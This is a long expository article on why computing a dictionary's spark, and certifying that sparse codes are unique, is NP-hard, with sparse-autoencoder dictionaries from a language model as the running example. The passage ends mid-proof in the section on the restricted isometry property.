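# The computational hardness of computing spark and certifying sparse uniqueness

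## What has to be checked for a sparse representation to be unique

A sparse representation writes a vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors, called atoms, from a larger collection called a dictionary. The idea is old in signal processing. JPEG compression, for example, writes an image in a basis of waves because a few large coefficients then capture most of the image. A basis has as many vectors as the space has dimensions, and each signal has only one set of coefficients in it. The extra vectors in a dictionary allow sparser representations, but they also give every signal infinitely many representations, and the hope is that only one of them is very sparse. In *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals*, Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad (2009) ask when this is true, and whether a simple test can confirm that a candidate representation is the sparsest.

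These questions now also matter for the study of neural networks. Researchers train small auxiliary networks to break a language model's internal activations into sparse sums of atoms, and they read the atoms as candidate features, directions that represent concepts the model uses. If an activation has two equally sparse descriptions, there is no mathematical reason to prefer one. Checking that no other description is as sparse would remove this doubt, and complexity theory addresses how much computation such a check would require.

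### Spark and the nullspace

The dictionary is a matrix D with m rows and n columns, where n is larger than m and each column is an atom. A code is a vector z of n coefficients that represents the signal x = Dz. It is k-sparse if at most k of its entries are nonzero. Adding any vector v with Dv = 0 to z leaves the signal unchanged. These vectors v form the nullspace of D, and each nonzero one is a linear dependence among the atoms that correspond to its nonzero entries.

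The spark of D is the smallest number of linearly dependent columns, or equivalently the fewest nonzero entries in any nonzero nullspace vector. Gaussian elimination quickly finds the rank, which is the largest number of linearly independent columns, but computing the spark directly from its definition means searching through subsets of columns. A column of zeros makes the spark 1, and a pair of parallel columns makes it at most 2. Any m + 1 vectors in an m-dimensional space are dependent, so the spark never exceeds m + 1. Matroid theorists call the spark the girth, and psychometricians use the Kruskal rank, which is one less.

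Every signal has at most one k-sparse code if and only if spark(D) > 2k. To prove this, first suppose that two different k-sparse codes z and z′ represent the same signal. Then D(z − z′) = 0, so z − z′ is a nonzero nullspace vector with at most 2k nonzero entries, at most k from each code. Therefore spark(D) ≤ 2k. Conversely, suppose spark(D) ≤ 2k. Then some nonzero nullspace vector v has at most 2k nonzero entries. Split these entries into two groups of at most k. Let z contain the first group and z′ the second with its signs reversed, with zeros elsewhere in both. Then z − z′ = v, so Dz = Dz′, and the same signal has two different k-sparse codes.

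Bruckstein and colleagues prove a slightly stronger version of the first half. They show that a code with fewer than spark(D)/2 nonzero entries is the sparsest code of its signal. Anyone who knew the spark could therefore confirm that such a code is the sparsest possible by counting its nonzero entries. This is unusual in combinatorial optimisation, where one can normally hope to check only that no small change improves a proposed solution.

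A small matrix from Tillmann and Pfetsch (2012), in *The Computational Complexity of the Restricted Isometry Property, the Nullspace Property*, shows how uniqueness fails. Its four columns are (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1). The first two are equal, so the spark is 2, and the condition spark(D) > 2k already fails at k = 1. The signal (1, 1, 0) has two 1-sparse codes, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), even though the matrix has full rank, 3. The nullspace consists of the multiples of (1, −1, 0, 0), so columns 1 and 2 form the matrix's only circuit. A circuit is a dependent set of columns that becomes independent when any one column is removed (the term comes from matroid theory and is unrelated to circuits in a neural network). Columns 1, 2 and 3 are also dependent, but they are not a circuit, because columns 1 and 2 remain dependent when column 3 is removed.

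A dictionary with a low spark can still give a unique sparsest code to a signal if that code doesn't use the linearly dependent atoms. For example, the signal (0, 0, 1) has the code (0, 0, 1, 0), and all its other codes have three nonzero entries. Spark doesn't identify these signals because a guarantee based on it has to hold for every signal at once.

### A dictionary taken from a language model

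The auxiliary networks are sparse autoencoders (SAEs). *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) explains that they use an overcomplete dictionary because single neurons respond in unrelated contexts. A leading hypothesis is that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, along directions that are not orthogonal. Researchers use SAEs to try to recover those directions.

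Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, released more than 400 SAEs for Google's open Gemma 2 models. The encoder of each SAE multiplies an activation vector by a matrix, adds a bias, and sets every entry below a learned threshold to zero. The result is the code. The decoder multiplies the code by a second matrix, whose columns are the atoms, and adds another bias. Training keeps the atoms at unit length and minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty proportional to the number of nonzero entries in the code.

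The running example is one of the smallest of these dictionaries, a Gemma 2 2B SAE with n = 2^14 = 16,384 atoms, the narrowest width for that model. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) gives the model's embedding dimension as m = 2,304, which is also the length of the vectors in its residual stream, the running sum that each layer reads and adds to. The dictionary therefore has about seven atoms per dimension, and its nullspace has at least 14,080 dimensions. Its spark is at most 2,305, so uniqueness can be guaranteed for all k-sparse codes only if k ≤ 1,152. Google has since released a second suite, for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters, so this example is relatively small.

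To check uniqueness, we first have to choose a sparsity k. Lieberum and colleagues report an average of about 50 nonzero entries per code for some of their SAEs. If we take k = 50, uniqueness requires a spark above 100. But the number of active atoms varies across tokens, and a guarantee for k = 50 doesn't cover an activation that uses 80 atoms.

SAE codes also contain no negative entries, so a dictionary can fail the spark test and still have unique k-sparse codes. A spark above 2k still guarantees uniqueness, but the proof of the converse relied on reversing signs. For example, two opposite atoms, d and −d, are linearly dependent, so the spark is 2. But a positive multiple of d is never a positive multiple of −d, so the pair causes no ambiguity between non-negative 1-sparse codes. For non-negative codes, uniqueness fails exactly when some nonzero nullspace vector has at most k positive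 and at most k negative entries.

The theorem is too weak for an SAE in one respect, because it assumes that x = Dz exactly, while an SAE leaves a reconstruction error. A useful guarantee would also rule out different sparse codes that produce nearly the same signal. A large spark does not rule these out, because two atoms a thousandth of a degree apart still count as linearly independent.

### Measures of near-dependence

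The restricted isometry constant δₖ measures how close a dictionary D comes to linear dependence. It is the smallest δ for which D multiplies the squared length of every k-sparse vector by a factor between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. D maps every nullspace vector to zero, so if a nonzero one has at most 2k nonzero entries, δ₂ₖ is at least 1. Hence δ₂ₖ < 1 guarantees that every k-sparse code is unique. The condition is not necessary, because δ₂ₖ also depends on the scale of the atoms. An atom of length 2 multiplies squared length by four, which pushes the constant to 3 or more however independent the atoms are. Tillmann and Pfetsch point out that only the lower bound matters for uniqueness. If D is first multiplied by a small enough positive number, δ₂ₖ < 1 and spark(D) > 2k are equivalent.

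A unique sparse code still has to be found. The usual method is l1 minimisation, which picks the code of the signal whose entries have the smallest sum of absolute values, and linear programming does this efficiently. A restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ below √2 − 1, about 0.41, is sufficient but again not necessary for l1 minimisation to recover every k-sparse code.

The nullspace constant αₖ is the largest share of a nullspace vector's absolute sum that k of its entries can hold. The condition αₖ < 1/2 is necessary and sufficient for l1 minimisation to recover every k-sparse code. It is sufficient but not necessary for every k-sparse code to be unique. It guarantees uniqueness because it rules out nonzero nullspace vectors with at most 2k nonzero entries, in which the k largest entries would hold at least half of the sum. The atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1/4, 1/4) show that it is not necessary.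 No two are parallel, so the spark is 3 and every 1-sparse code is unique. The signal (1/4, 1/4) has the 1-sparse code (0, 0, 1), whose absolute sum is 1, but l1 minimisation returns (1/4, 1/4, 0), whose sum is 1/2. Recovery fails here because the atoms have unequal lengths, but it can also fail for unique codes with atoms of equal length when k is 2 or more.

Mutual coherence, written μ, is much simpler. It is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, and it is the only measure here with an obvious fast algorithm. In the running example, a computer can quickly find it by comparing 134 million pairs. Low coherence is sufficient but not necessary for uniqueness and for l1 recovery, and it guarantees them only up to a sparsity level that Tillmann and Pfetsch describe as quite often too small to be of practical use.

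### What it means for a problem to be hard

A yes-or-no problem is in the class P if some algorithm answers it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length. It is in NP if every yes answer has a certificate, a piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of searching for a clique of 300 Facebook users, a group who are all friends with one another. A computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 friendships, but nobody knows a method of finding one that is significantly faster than trying all groups of 300. The class coNP contains the problems whose no answers have certificates that can be checked in polynomial time.

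A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time procedure that solves A using a solver for B, which shows that A is no harder than B, up to polynomial factors. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. Reductions can be chained, so a problem can be proved NP-hard by reducing a single known NP-hard problem to it. Bandeira, Dobriban and colleagues (2012), in *Certifying the Restricted Isometry Property is Hard*, warn that "NP-hard" means more than "takes a lot of computing". For example, deciding whether two graphs are identical up to relabelling has long looked difficult, but nobody has shown it to be NP-hard.

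A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem would prove that P = NP. Most theorists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it, so hardness results include the condition "unless P = NP". In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the field had considered this analogue a warm-up for P ≠ NP since the late 1970s.

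NP-hardness also concerns only the worst case. If P ≠ NP, it rules out an algorithm that is fast and correct on every input. Fortnow notes in Computational Complexity that solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. Average-case hardness means that typical inputs drawn from a stated distribution are hard too. For dictionaries, the natural inputs are random matrices, and the natural tool is a certifier, an algorithm that never accepts a matrix lacking the property in question and accepts most random matrices that have it.

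### Short proofs of failure, no short proofs of success

A list of at most 2k dependent columns certifies a yes answer to the question "is spark(D) ≤ 2k?" In the running example with k = 50, checking the list means Gaussian elimination on a matrix of 2,304 rows and at most 100 columns, which takes tens of millions of arithmetic operations, or well under a second on a laptop. The question is therefore in NP, and Tillmann and Pfetsch prove it NP-complete by a reduction from the clique problem.

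But certifying a dictionary requires proving the opposite, that spark(D) > 2k. This question is in coNP, since a single dependent set of 2k atoms is enough to refute a false claim. The obvious way to prove a true one is to check that every set of 2k atoms is independent. At k = 1, that means checking the same 134 million pairs as the coherence calculation. At k = 2 there are about 3 × 10¹⁵ sets of four atoms, which could still be checked with a lot of computation. At k = 50 there are about 10²⁶³ sets of a hundred. For any fixed k the count grows only polynomially with n, but the exponent is 2k, so checking every set is impractical when k is 50.

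A set of at most 2k linearly dependent columns proves that spark(D) ≤ 2k, but no known form of short proof works for every dictionary with spark(D) > 2k. If one existed, a coNP-complete problem would lie in NP, and NP would equal coNP, which few theorists expect. The two questions are still equally hard to decide, because flipping the answer to one gives the answer to the other, so Tillmann and Pfetsch use "NP-hard" for both.

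The asymmetry is clearest for matrices with the largest possible spark, m + 1. Bruckstein and colleagues note that a matrix with independent Gaussian entries has this spark with probability 1. But Tillmann and Pfetsch also showed that deciding whether a given matrix has it is coNP-complete, and there is no known general way to write a short proof that a particular matrix does.

Some dictionaries have short proofs of uniqueness, even though certifying it is hard in general. If the coherence is low and k is small, the coherence itself is a certificate, and Bandeira and colleagues say explicitly that their hardness theorem allows for such matrices. Whether dictionaries extracted from neural networks are among these easy cases is an empirical question that a worst-case theorem can't settle.

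### Codes, dictionaries and training runs

A claim that a feature dictionary is the right one can mean several things, and spark bears directly on only one of them.

The narrowest claim is that, for a given dictionary D, no signal has two different k-sparse codes. This depends only on D and k, and it holds exactly when spark(D) > 2k. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) applies this condition to SAEs and notes that practitioners often use surrogates instead because computing spark is NP-hard.

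A stronger claim is that only one dictionary fits the data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, writes each activation as D\*z\* plus noise, where D\* is an unobserved ground-truth dictionary. A dictionary is canonical if it is the only one, up to reordering and rescaling of its atoms, that represents the data at the given sparsity. Even the largest possible spark does not ensure this. If atom d₁ never appears in a code without atom d₂, as a feature for "dog" might never appear without one for "animal", then d₁ can be replaced by d₁ + d₂. Since z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ = z₁(d₁ + d₂) + (z₂ − z₁)d₂, every signal has a code in the new dictionary with no more nonzero entries than before. The data must vary enough to distinguish the atoms, and uniqueness theorems for learned dictionaries state how much variation is enough.

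According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the classical theorems also require the dictionary to have low coherence, while high coherence is probably unavoidable in language model activations. If so, the best-known sufficient conditions fail for the dictionaries of most interest, which leaves open whether sparse representations in those dictionaries are unique.

Even if the data admit only one dictionary, a trained SAE may not have found it. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) traces part of the problem to the encoder. The usual SAE encoder is a nearly linear map, which seems too simple to reproduce the solutions of the sparse coding problem, and practical identifiability theory exists only for those solutions. Lieberum and colleagues hoped their release would help with several open problems, including whether SAEs really find the "true" concepts in a model.

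Knowing the spark would settle the claim about codes but not, by itself, either of the other two. It still matters for them because the standard uniqueness theorems for learned dictionaries assume a spark condition, which anyone applying such a theorem to an actual matrix has to check first.

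## Proofs that computing spark and the sparsest representation is NP-hard

Finding the sparsest code of a given signal x in a dictionary D was known to be NP-hard long before anyone proved the same for computing the spark. Garey and Johnson listed this closely related problem in their 1979 catalogue of NP-complete problems as MP5, "minimum weight solution to linear equations". It is a good starting point because its proof is short, and because the reason that proof doesn't cover spark explains why the spark result took so much longer.

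### The sparsest code of a single signal

The proof is a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets. An instance consists of m elements and n triples of these elements, and the question is whether some of the triples together contain every element exactly once. If m is not a multiple of 3, the answer is no. In *NP-hardness of ℓ0 minimization problems*, Nguyen, Soussen and colleagues adapt the following construction from a 1995 paper by Natarajan. The dictionary D has one row for each element and one column for each triple, with a 1 where the triple contains the element and a 0 elsewhere. Every entry of the signal x is 1.

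An exact cover contains m/3 triples. If one exists, giving each of its triples the coefficient 1 produces x, so x has a code with m/3 nonzero entries. Conversely, suppose that x has a code with at most m/3 nonzero entries. Each column has nonzero entries in only three rows, so the columns the code uses can cover all m rows only if there are exactly m/3 of them and no two overlap. Their triples then form an exact cover. An efficient algorithm for finding sparsest codes would therefore also solve exact cover by 3-sets efficiently, by comparing the number of nonzero entries with m/3.

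The number of nonzero entries matters because the all-ones signal can have a code even when there is no exact cover. For example, with six elements and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {1, 4, 5}, {2, 4, 6} and {3, 5, 6}, any two triples share an element, so there is no exact cover. But every element lies in exactly two triples, so giving each triple a coefficient of 1/2 produces the all-ones signal. This is its only code, so the sparsest code has four nonzero entries, more than m/3 = 2. If we add the triple {4, 5, 6}, it forms an exact cover with {1, 2, 3}, and the sparsest code has two nonzero entries.

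Allowing reconstruction error and forbidding negative entries in the codes, as SAEs do, does not make the problem easier. Natarajan's version requires only that Dz lie within a distance ε of x. The argument still works for ε below 1, because any row that no chosen triple covers contributes an error of 1 by itself. Nguyen and colleagues observe that the code built from an exact cover contains only zeros and ones, so the proof still holds when negative coefficients are forbidden.

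Nguyen and colleagues also consider the penalised version, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ for every nonzero entry. For a fixed dictionary, the training loss of the Gemma Scope SAEs has this form. They prove the problem NP-hard for λ between 0 and 3, and they show that two earlier published proofs do not apply to it. One used a rescaling with the exponent 1/p, which is undefined at p = 0, the case that counts nonzero entries. The other needed a strict inequality that fails at zero. Their proof does not extend past 3 because a triple can remove at most 3 units of squared error, so with a larger penalty the best code is z = 0 whether or not an exact cover exists.

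Consequently, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can construct SAE encoders that return the best code for every dictionary and every signal.

### Why spark needs a proof of its own

Spark is defined by nonzero vectors z with Dz = 0, so computing it is different from finding the sparsest code of x = 0, which is z = 0. A natural way to relate the two problems is to append x to D as an extra column. If a nullspace vector of the larger matrix has a nonzero entry for that column, we can rescale the vector to make this entry −1, and the remaining entries are then a code of x. Tillmann and Pfetsch use this link to MP5 to prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given column belongs to a circuit of at most a given size.

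The spark, however, is the size of the smallest circuit anywhere in the matrix, and that circuit may not involve x. For example, the columns for the triples {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6}, {1, 2, 4} and {3, 5, 6} are linearly dependent, because the first two have the same sum as the last two. If a list of triples on 300 elements includes these four, the spark is at most 4. An exact cover needs 100 triples, so knowing the spark wouldn't help determine whether an exact cover exists.

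Reducing spark to sparsest codes is easy. Given a solver for sparsest codes, we can compute the spark by finding the sparsest code of each atom in terms of all the other atoms, adding one for the atom itself, and taking the smallest result. This takes one query per atom, or 16,384 in the running example, so computing spark is no harder than finding sparsest codes, up to a factor of n. But proving that spark is NP-hard requires a reduction to spark, and Tillmann and Pfetsch knew of no easy one from sparsest codes. A reduction from sparsest codes must exist because both decision problems are NP-complete, but the general theory gives only a roundabout one.

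### Earlier results on smallest dependent sets

Claims that the spark is hard to compute are older than the term "spark". Coleman and Pothen, in *The Null Space Problem I*, studied how to find the sparsest basis of a nullspace. In principle, a greedy algorithm can do this by repeatedly adding the sparsest nullspace vector that is independent of those already chosen. But they concluded that the problem is NP-hard, because finding even one sparsest nullspace vector is NP-complete. Tillmann and Pfetsch trace a similar early claim to McCormick's 1983 thesis, *A Combinatorial Approach to Some Sparse Matrix Problems*.

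The thesis credits its proof to Stockmeyer. Because the thesis is difficult to obtain, *Full Spark Frames* (Alexeev, Cahill and Mixon, 2011) reproduces the argument. The proof concerns transversal matroids, in which independence is defined by matching instead of linear algebra. Each element has a list of permitted partners, and a set of elements is independent if all its members can be matched to different partners.

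The reduction starts from the clique problem of deciding whether a graph contains q vertices that are all joined to one another. The elements of the matroid are the edges of the graph. The permitted partners of an edge are its two end vertices and s = q(q − 1)/2 − q − 1 additional partners shared by all edges. A q-clique has q(q − 1)/2 edges but only q + s partners between them, which is one too few, so its edges form a dependent set. A counting argument shows that every smaller set is independent, and that a set of this size is dependent only if it consists of the edges of a q-clique.

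This proves that finding the smallest dependent set of a transversal matroid is NP-hard. To extend the result to spark, we can build a matrix with a row for each partner and a column for each edge, putting random integers in the permitted positions and zeros elsewhere. If the integers come from a large enough range, the columns have the same dependent sets as the matroid with probability at least 1/2. Computing spark is therefore NP-hard under randomised reductions, meaning that a fast algorithm for spark would give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP. Alexeev and colleagues describe the assumption that no such algorithm exists as slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and nearly as widely believed.

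Khachiyan (1995), in *On the Complexity of Approximating Extremal Determinants in Matrices*, removed the randomness for one case by proving that it is NP-hard to decide whether a matrix with m rows has m linearly dependent columns. According to Bandeira and colleagues, the proof is a reduction from Subset Sum that uses matrices with Vandermonde parts. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a given list add up to a given target. In a Vandermonde matrix, each column contains the powers 1, t, t² and so on of a number t assigned to that column.

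A classical identity connects linear dependence to sums. Suppose each column is (1, t, …, tᵐ⁻², tᵐ), with the power tᵐ⁻¹ left out. The determinant of any m such columns is the product of the differences between their values of t, multiplied by the sum of those values. If the values are distinct, the columns are dependent exactly when the values add up to zero. For example, when m = 3, the values 1, 2 and −3 give the columns (1, 1, 1), (1, 2, 8) and (1, −3, −27), whose determinant is zero. Subtracting T/m from every number turns a search for m numbers with sum T into a search for m numbers with sum zero, so finding m dependent columns is as hard as finding m numbers with a prescribed sum.

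Vardy (1997), in *The intractability of computing the minimum distance of a code*, proved a 1978 conjecture of Berlekamp, McEliece and van Tilborg that computing the minimum distance of a binary linear code is NP-hard. The minimum distance is the smallest number of positions in which two distinct codewords differ. It equals the smallest number of linearly dependent columns in the code's parity-check matrix, so computing spark is NP-hard in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. This does not by itself settle the question for dependent sets of all sizes in ordinary arithmetic.

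A matrix of zeros and ones can have different dependent sets over the real numbers than modulo 2. The columns (1, 1, 0), (0, 1, 1) and (1, 0, 1) add up to (2, 2, 2), so they are dependent modulo 2, but over the reals their determinant is 2 and they are independent. We also can't always replace a binary matrix with a real one that has the same dependent sets. The binary matroids for which this is possible are called regular, and Kapadia's *Finding Shortest Circuits in Binary Matroids* gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the smallest circuit of any regular matroid. Vardy's theorem therefore can't be carried over to the reals simply by reinterpreting the matrices.

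### The reduction from clique to spark

Tillmann (2013) writes in his dissertation that researchers in compressed sensing had long suspected that spark and related conditions were intractable, but had no rigorous proofs. Tillmann and Pfetsch gave a deterministic proof for real matrices that does not depend on Khachiyan's special case. Like McCormick's proof, theirs starts from the clique problem and uses the same number s, but it replaces the s shared partners with s rows of powers.

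For a graph and a clique size q, the matrix has one column per edge. Its upper part is the graph's incidence matrix, which has one row per vertex, and each edge's column has a 1 in the rows of the edge's two endpoints. The lower part has s = q(q − 1)/2 − q − 1 Vandermonde rows, in which each column contains successive powers of its own number.

The proof depends on the rank of a set of columns, and the two parts of the matrix contribute to it separately. In the upper part, the columns for the edges of a connected graph on v vertices have rank v if the graph contains an odd cycle, and v − 1 if it doesn't. Without an odd cycle, the vertices split into two groups with every edge running between them, so the rows of one group have the same sum as the rows of the other, which lowers the rank by one. If the graph is disconnected, the rank is the sum of the ranks of its connected components.

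The s lower rows increase the rank by s, or by less if that is enough to make the columns independent. Distinct numbers alone don't guarantee this, since the rows of powers might be linearly dependent on the incidence rows. Tillmann and Pfetsch prevent this by choosing very large numbers. The number of bits needed to write the entries still grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, so a computer can construct the matrix in polynomial time.

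A set of edges is therefore dependent exactly when it has more edges than its incidence rank plus s. A q-clique has q(q − 1)/2 = q + s + 1 edges, and their incidence rank is q, so they are dependent. If we remove any one edge, q + s edges remain and their incidence rank is still q, so their columns are independent. The clique's columns therefore form a circuit.

For the converse, suppose a dependent set has q(q − 1)/2 edges. Its incidence rank is then at most q. When q is at least 5, a set with this many edges and rank at most q must consist of all the edges among q vertices, so it is a q-clique. A dependent set with one edge fewer would need an incidence rank of at most q − 1, but a set of that rank has at most q(q − 1)/2 − (q − 1) edges. The same argument rules out smaller dependent sets. So no circuit is smaller than q(q − 1)/2, and one of exactly this size exists if and only if the graph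 has a q-clique. Deciding whether the spark is at most q(q − 1)/2 therefore decides the clique problem.

The proof requires q > 4 because it fails for q = 4. The graph that joins each of two vertices to each of three others has six edges and no odd cycle, so its incidence rank is 4, the same as for the six edges of a 4-clique. With s = 1, these six columns form a circuit even though the graph contains no 4-clique. The restriction does not weaken the hardness result, because a computer can find cliques of up to four vertices in polynomial time by trying every group.

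Consider a clique on the five vertices a to e, and a sixth vertex f with edges only to a and b. For q = 5 there are s = 10 − 5 − 1 = 4 Vandermonde rows, so the matrix has 6 + 4 = 10 rows. It has 12 columns, one for each edge:

| | ab | ac | ad | ae | bc | bd | be | cd | ce | de | af | bf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
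| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| e | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| f | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| four rows of powers | * | * | * | * | * | * | * | * | * | * | * | * |

The ten clique columns all have a zero in row f, so they occupy only nine nonzero rows, and ten vectors in a nine-dimensional space are dependent. Any nine of them have incidence rank 5 and total rank 9, so they are independent. The spark is 10. Deleting the edge cd from the graph leaves a matrix with ten rows and eleven columns. No 5-clique remains, and the spark rises to 11, the largest value possible for a matrix with ten rows. The clique changes the spark by one, and an algorithm that computes spark has to detect that difference.

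Applying the theorem to unique sparse codes requires a small adjustment. Uniqueness fails when the spark is at most 2k, which is even, but q(q − 1)/2 is odd for some clique sizes q, such as 6 and 7. Adding one or two vertices, each joined to every other vertex, increases the clique size by the same number and can always make q(q − 1)/2 even. Deciding whether every k-sparse code is unique is therefore also NP-hard, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would solve the clique problem.

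### Full spark

A matrix with m rows has full spark if its spark is m + 1, which means that every set of m columns is linearly independent. The direct test computes the determinant of every set of m columns. In the running example, the number of these sets has almost 2,900 digits.

But Alexeev and colleagues mention a possible shortcut, an easily computed expression for the product of all the determinants. This product is nonzero exactly when the matrix has full spark. Some families of matrices do have shortcuts. A Vandermonde matrix has full spark if and only if its columns are built from distinct numbers, which a computer can check by sorting them. Alexeev and colleagues also found a simple test for matrices made of rows of a discrete Fourier transform matrix whose order is a power of a prime.

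They then proved that no efficient test for full spark works for all matrices, under the randomised assumption described above. Their proof shows that such a test could be used to compute the spark itself. To find out whether spark(D) > j, they multiply D on the left by a random matrix with j rows, drawn from a Vandermonde matrix. The product has n columns of length j. Any j columns that are dependent in D remain dependent in the product. If the range of choices is large enough, with high probability all sets of j independent columns also remain independent. In that case, the product has full spark exactly when spark(D) > j. In the running example with k = 50, testing whether the spark exceeds 100 would become testing whether a matrix with 100 rows and 16,384 columns has full spark.

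Tillmann and Pfetsch prove, without using randomness, that deciding whether a matrix has full spark is coNP-complete. Khachiyan's theorem is also relevant, because a matrix with m rows fails to have full spark exactly when some m of its columns are linearly dependent.

Full spark is hard to verify even though it is extremely common, including among matrices that aren't random. Alexeev and colleagues prove that every matrix is arbitrarily close to one with full spark, so even a dictionary with two identical atoms can acquire it through a change too small to measure. Full spark in a trained dictionary would therefore be unsurprising and offer little reassurance. The restricted isometry and nullspace constants are more informative, but evaluating them is also NP-hard.

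### What worst-case hardness leaves open

These theorems concern only the worst case, and the matrices in the proofs are very different from an SAE decoder. In the clique reduction, most entries in the upper rows are zero, and the lower rows contain huge integers. A decoder matrix is dense, and each entry takes up a small, fixed number of bits.

Some NP-hard problems become easy when their integers are small. For example, a simple table-filling algorithm then solves Subset Sum quickly. Tillmann explains that a problem is strongly NP-hard if it remains intractable without large numbers. The clique reduction doesn't establish this for spark, because the values of its entries grow exponentially with the size of the graph, even though the number of digits in each entry does not. The reduction from exact cover avoids large numbers because its dictionary contains only zeros and ones, but it applies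 to sparsest codes, not to spark.

Another gap arises because SAE codes can't have negative entries, so their uniqueness depends on the signs of the entries in nullspace vectors. The clique reduction controls how many of those entries are nonzero, but not how many are positive or negative. It therefore doesn't show by itself that uniqueness is hard to decide for non-negative codes. The exact cover reduction does show that finding the sparsest non-negative code of a given signal is NP-hard.

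There are also large families of matrices for which computing the spark is easy. The best-known comes from changing signs in a graph's incidence matrix so that each edge's column has a 1 at one end and a −1 at the other. The columns along any cycle can then be added or subtracted so that they cancel. For example, the columns of a triangle become (1, −1, 0), (0, 1, −1) and (−1, 0, 1), which add up to zero. The circuits of the matrix are now exactly the cycles of the graph (its matroid is called graphic), so the spark is the length of the shortest cycle. We can find it by removing each edge in turn, computing the length of the shortest path between its two ends, adding one, and taking the smallest result. Each of these searches is fast, even in a graph with millions of edges, where checking every set of edges would be infeasible.

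Kapadia's algorithm for regular matroids extends this idea. Seymour proved that every regular matroid can be assembled in a tree-shaped pattern from graphic matroids, their duals and copies of one exceptional ten-element matroid. The algorithm starts at a leaf of the tree and finds the smallest circuits in that piece, both those that avoid its connection to the rest and those that use it. It then adds a weight to the neighbouring piece to record the fewest elements needed to use the connection, discards the leaf and repeats until one piece is left.

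In *Computing Girth and Cogirth in Perturbed Graphic Matroids*, Geelen and Kapadia (2015) gave a randomised polynomial-time algorithm that finds the smallest circuit, in arithmetic modulo 2, for matrices that differ from the incidence matrix of a graph by a matrix of fixed rank. The running time grows roughly as the seventh power of the number of rows, so the algorithm is mainly of theoretical interest. The result supports a conjecture by Geelen, Gerards and Whittle that the smallest circuit is easy to find in every proper minor-closed class of binary matroids. Such a class is closed under deleting and contracting elements and does not contain all binary matroids.

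That algorithm requires a fixed rank. The clique reduction also starts from an incidence matrix, but the number of rows it adds grows roughly as half the square of the clique size, so no fixed bound covers all its instances. An SAE decoder is even further from these easy families, because its atoms are dense vectors with thousands of unrelated entries and nothing in training pushes them towards the incidence matrix of a graph.

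## Proofs that restricted isometry and nullspace constants are NP-hard

An SAE reproduces activations only approximately, so near-dependence among its atoms matters as well as the exact dependence that spark measures. If two k-sparse codes z and z′ both reproduce a signal to within a distance ε, then D(z − z′) has length at most 2ε. Since z − z′ has at most 2k nonzero entries, the codes are at most 2ε/√(1 − δ₂ₖ) apart. This bound is 2.6ε when δ₂ₖ = 0.41 and 2,000ε when δ₂ₖ = 1 − 10⁻⁶. In the second case, very different codes may describe the same activation almost equally well, even though no signal has two exact k-sparse codes.

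The nullspace constant plays a similar role for l1 minimisation. A code is often only approximately sparse, with k large entries and a tail of small ones. For such codes, a theorem in *Testing the Nullspace Property using Semidefinite Programming* (2008) shows that the absolute errors in the recovered code add up to at most 2/(1 − 2αₖ) times the sum of the absolute values in the tail. This factor is 4 when αₖ = 1/4 and 100 when αₖ = 0.49, so it matters how far αₖ is below 1/2, as well as whether it is below.

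The restricted isometry constant is easy to compute for any single set of atoms. It is the largest distance from 1 of any eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products between the atoms. For two atoms of unit length, this distance is the absolute cosine between them, so δ₂ equals the mutual coherence, as Koiran and Zouzias (2011) note in *On the Certification of the Restricted Isometry Property*. Since δₖ never decreases as k grows, one pair of atoms with an absolute cosine above 0.41 is enough to show that δ₁₀₀ exceeds 0.41 in the running example. Showing that δ₁₀₀ is below 0.41 is much harder, because the obvious method computes eigenvalues for all 10²⁶³ sets of a hundred atoms.

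### From spark to restricted isometry

A matrix has the (k, δ) restricted isometry property if δₖ ≤ δ. Bandeira and colleagues, and independently Tillmann and Pfetsch, proved in 2012 that testing for this property is NP-hard. Both proofs rely on the hardness of computing spark. They convert the question of whether an integer matrix D has spark(D) > k into a question about restricted isometry.

Bandeira and colleagues first scale D so that the upper inequality always holds. Let P be the largest absolute value of any entry of D. Multiplying a vector by D increases its length by a factor of at most √(mn)·P, so they divide D by C, the smallest power of two that is at least √(mn)·P. The scaled matrix never lengthens a vector, so it satisfies the upper inequality for every δ, and it has the same dependent sets as D. Dividing by a power of two keeps the binary expansions of the entries finite.

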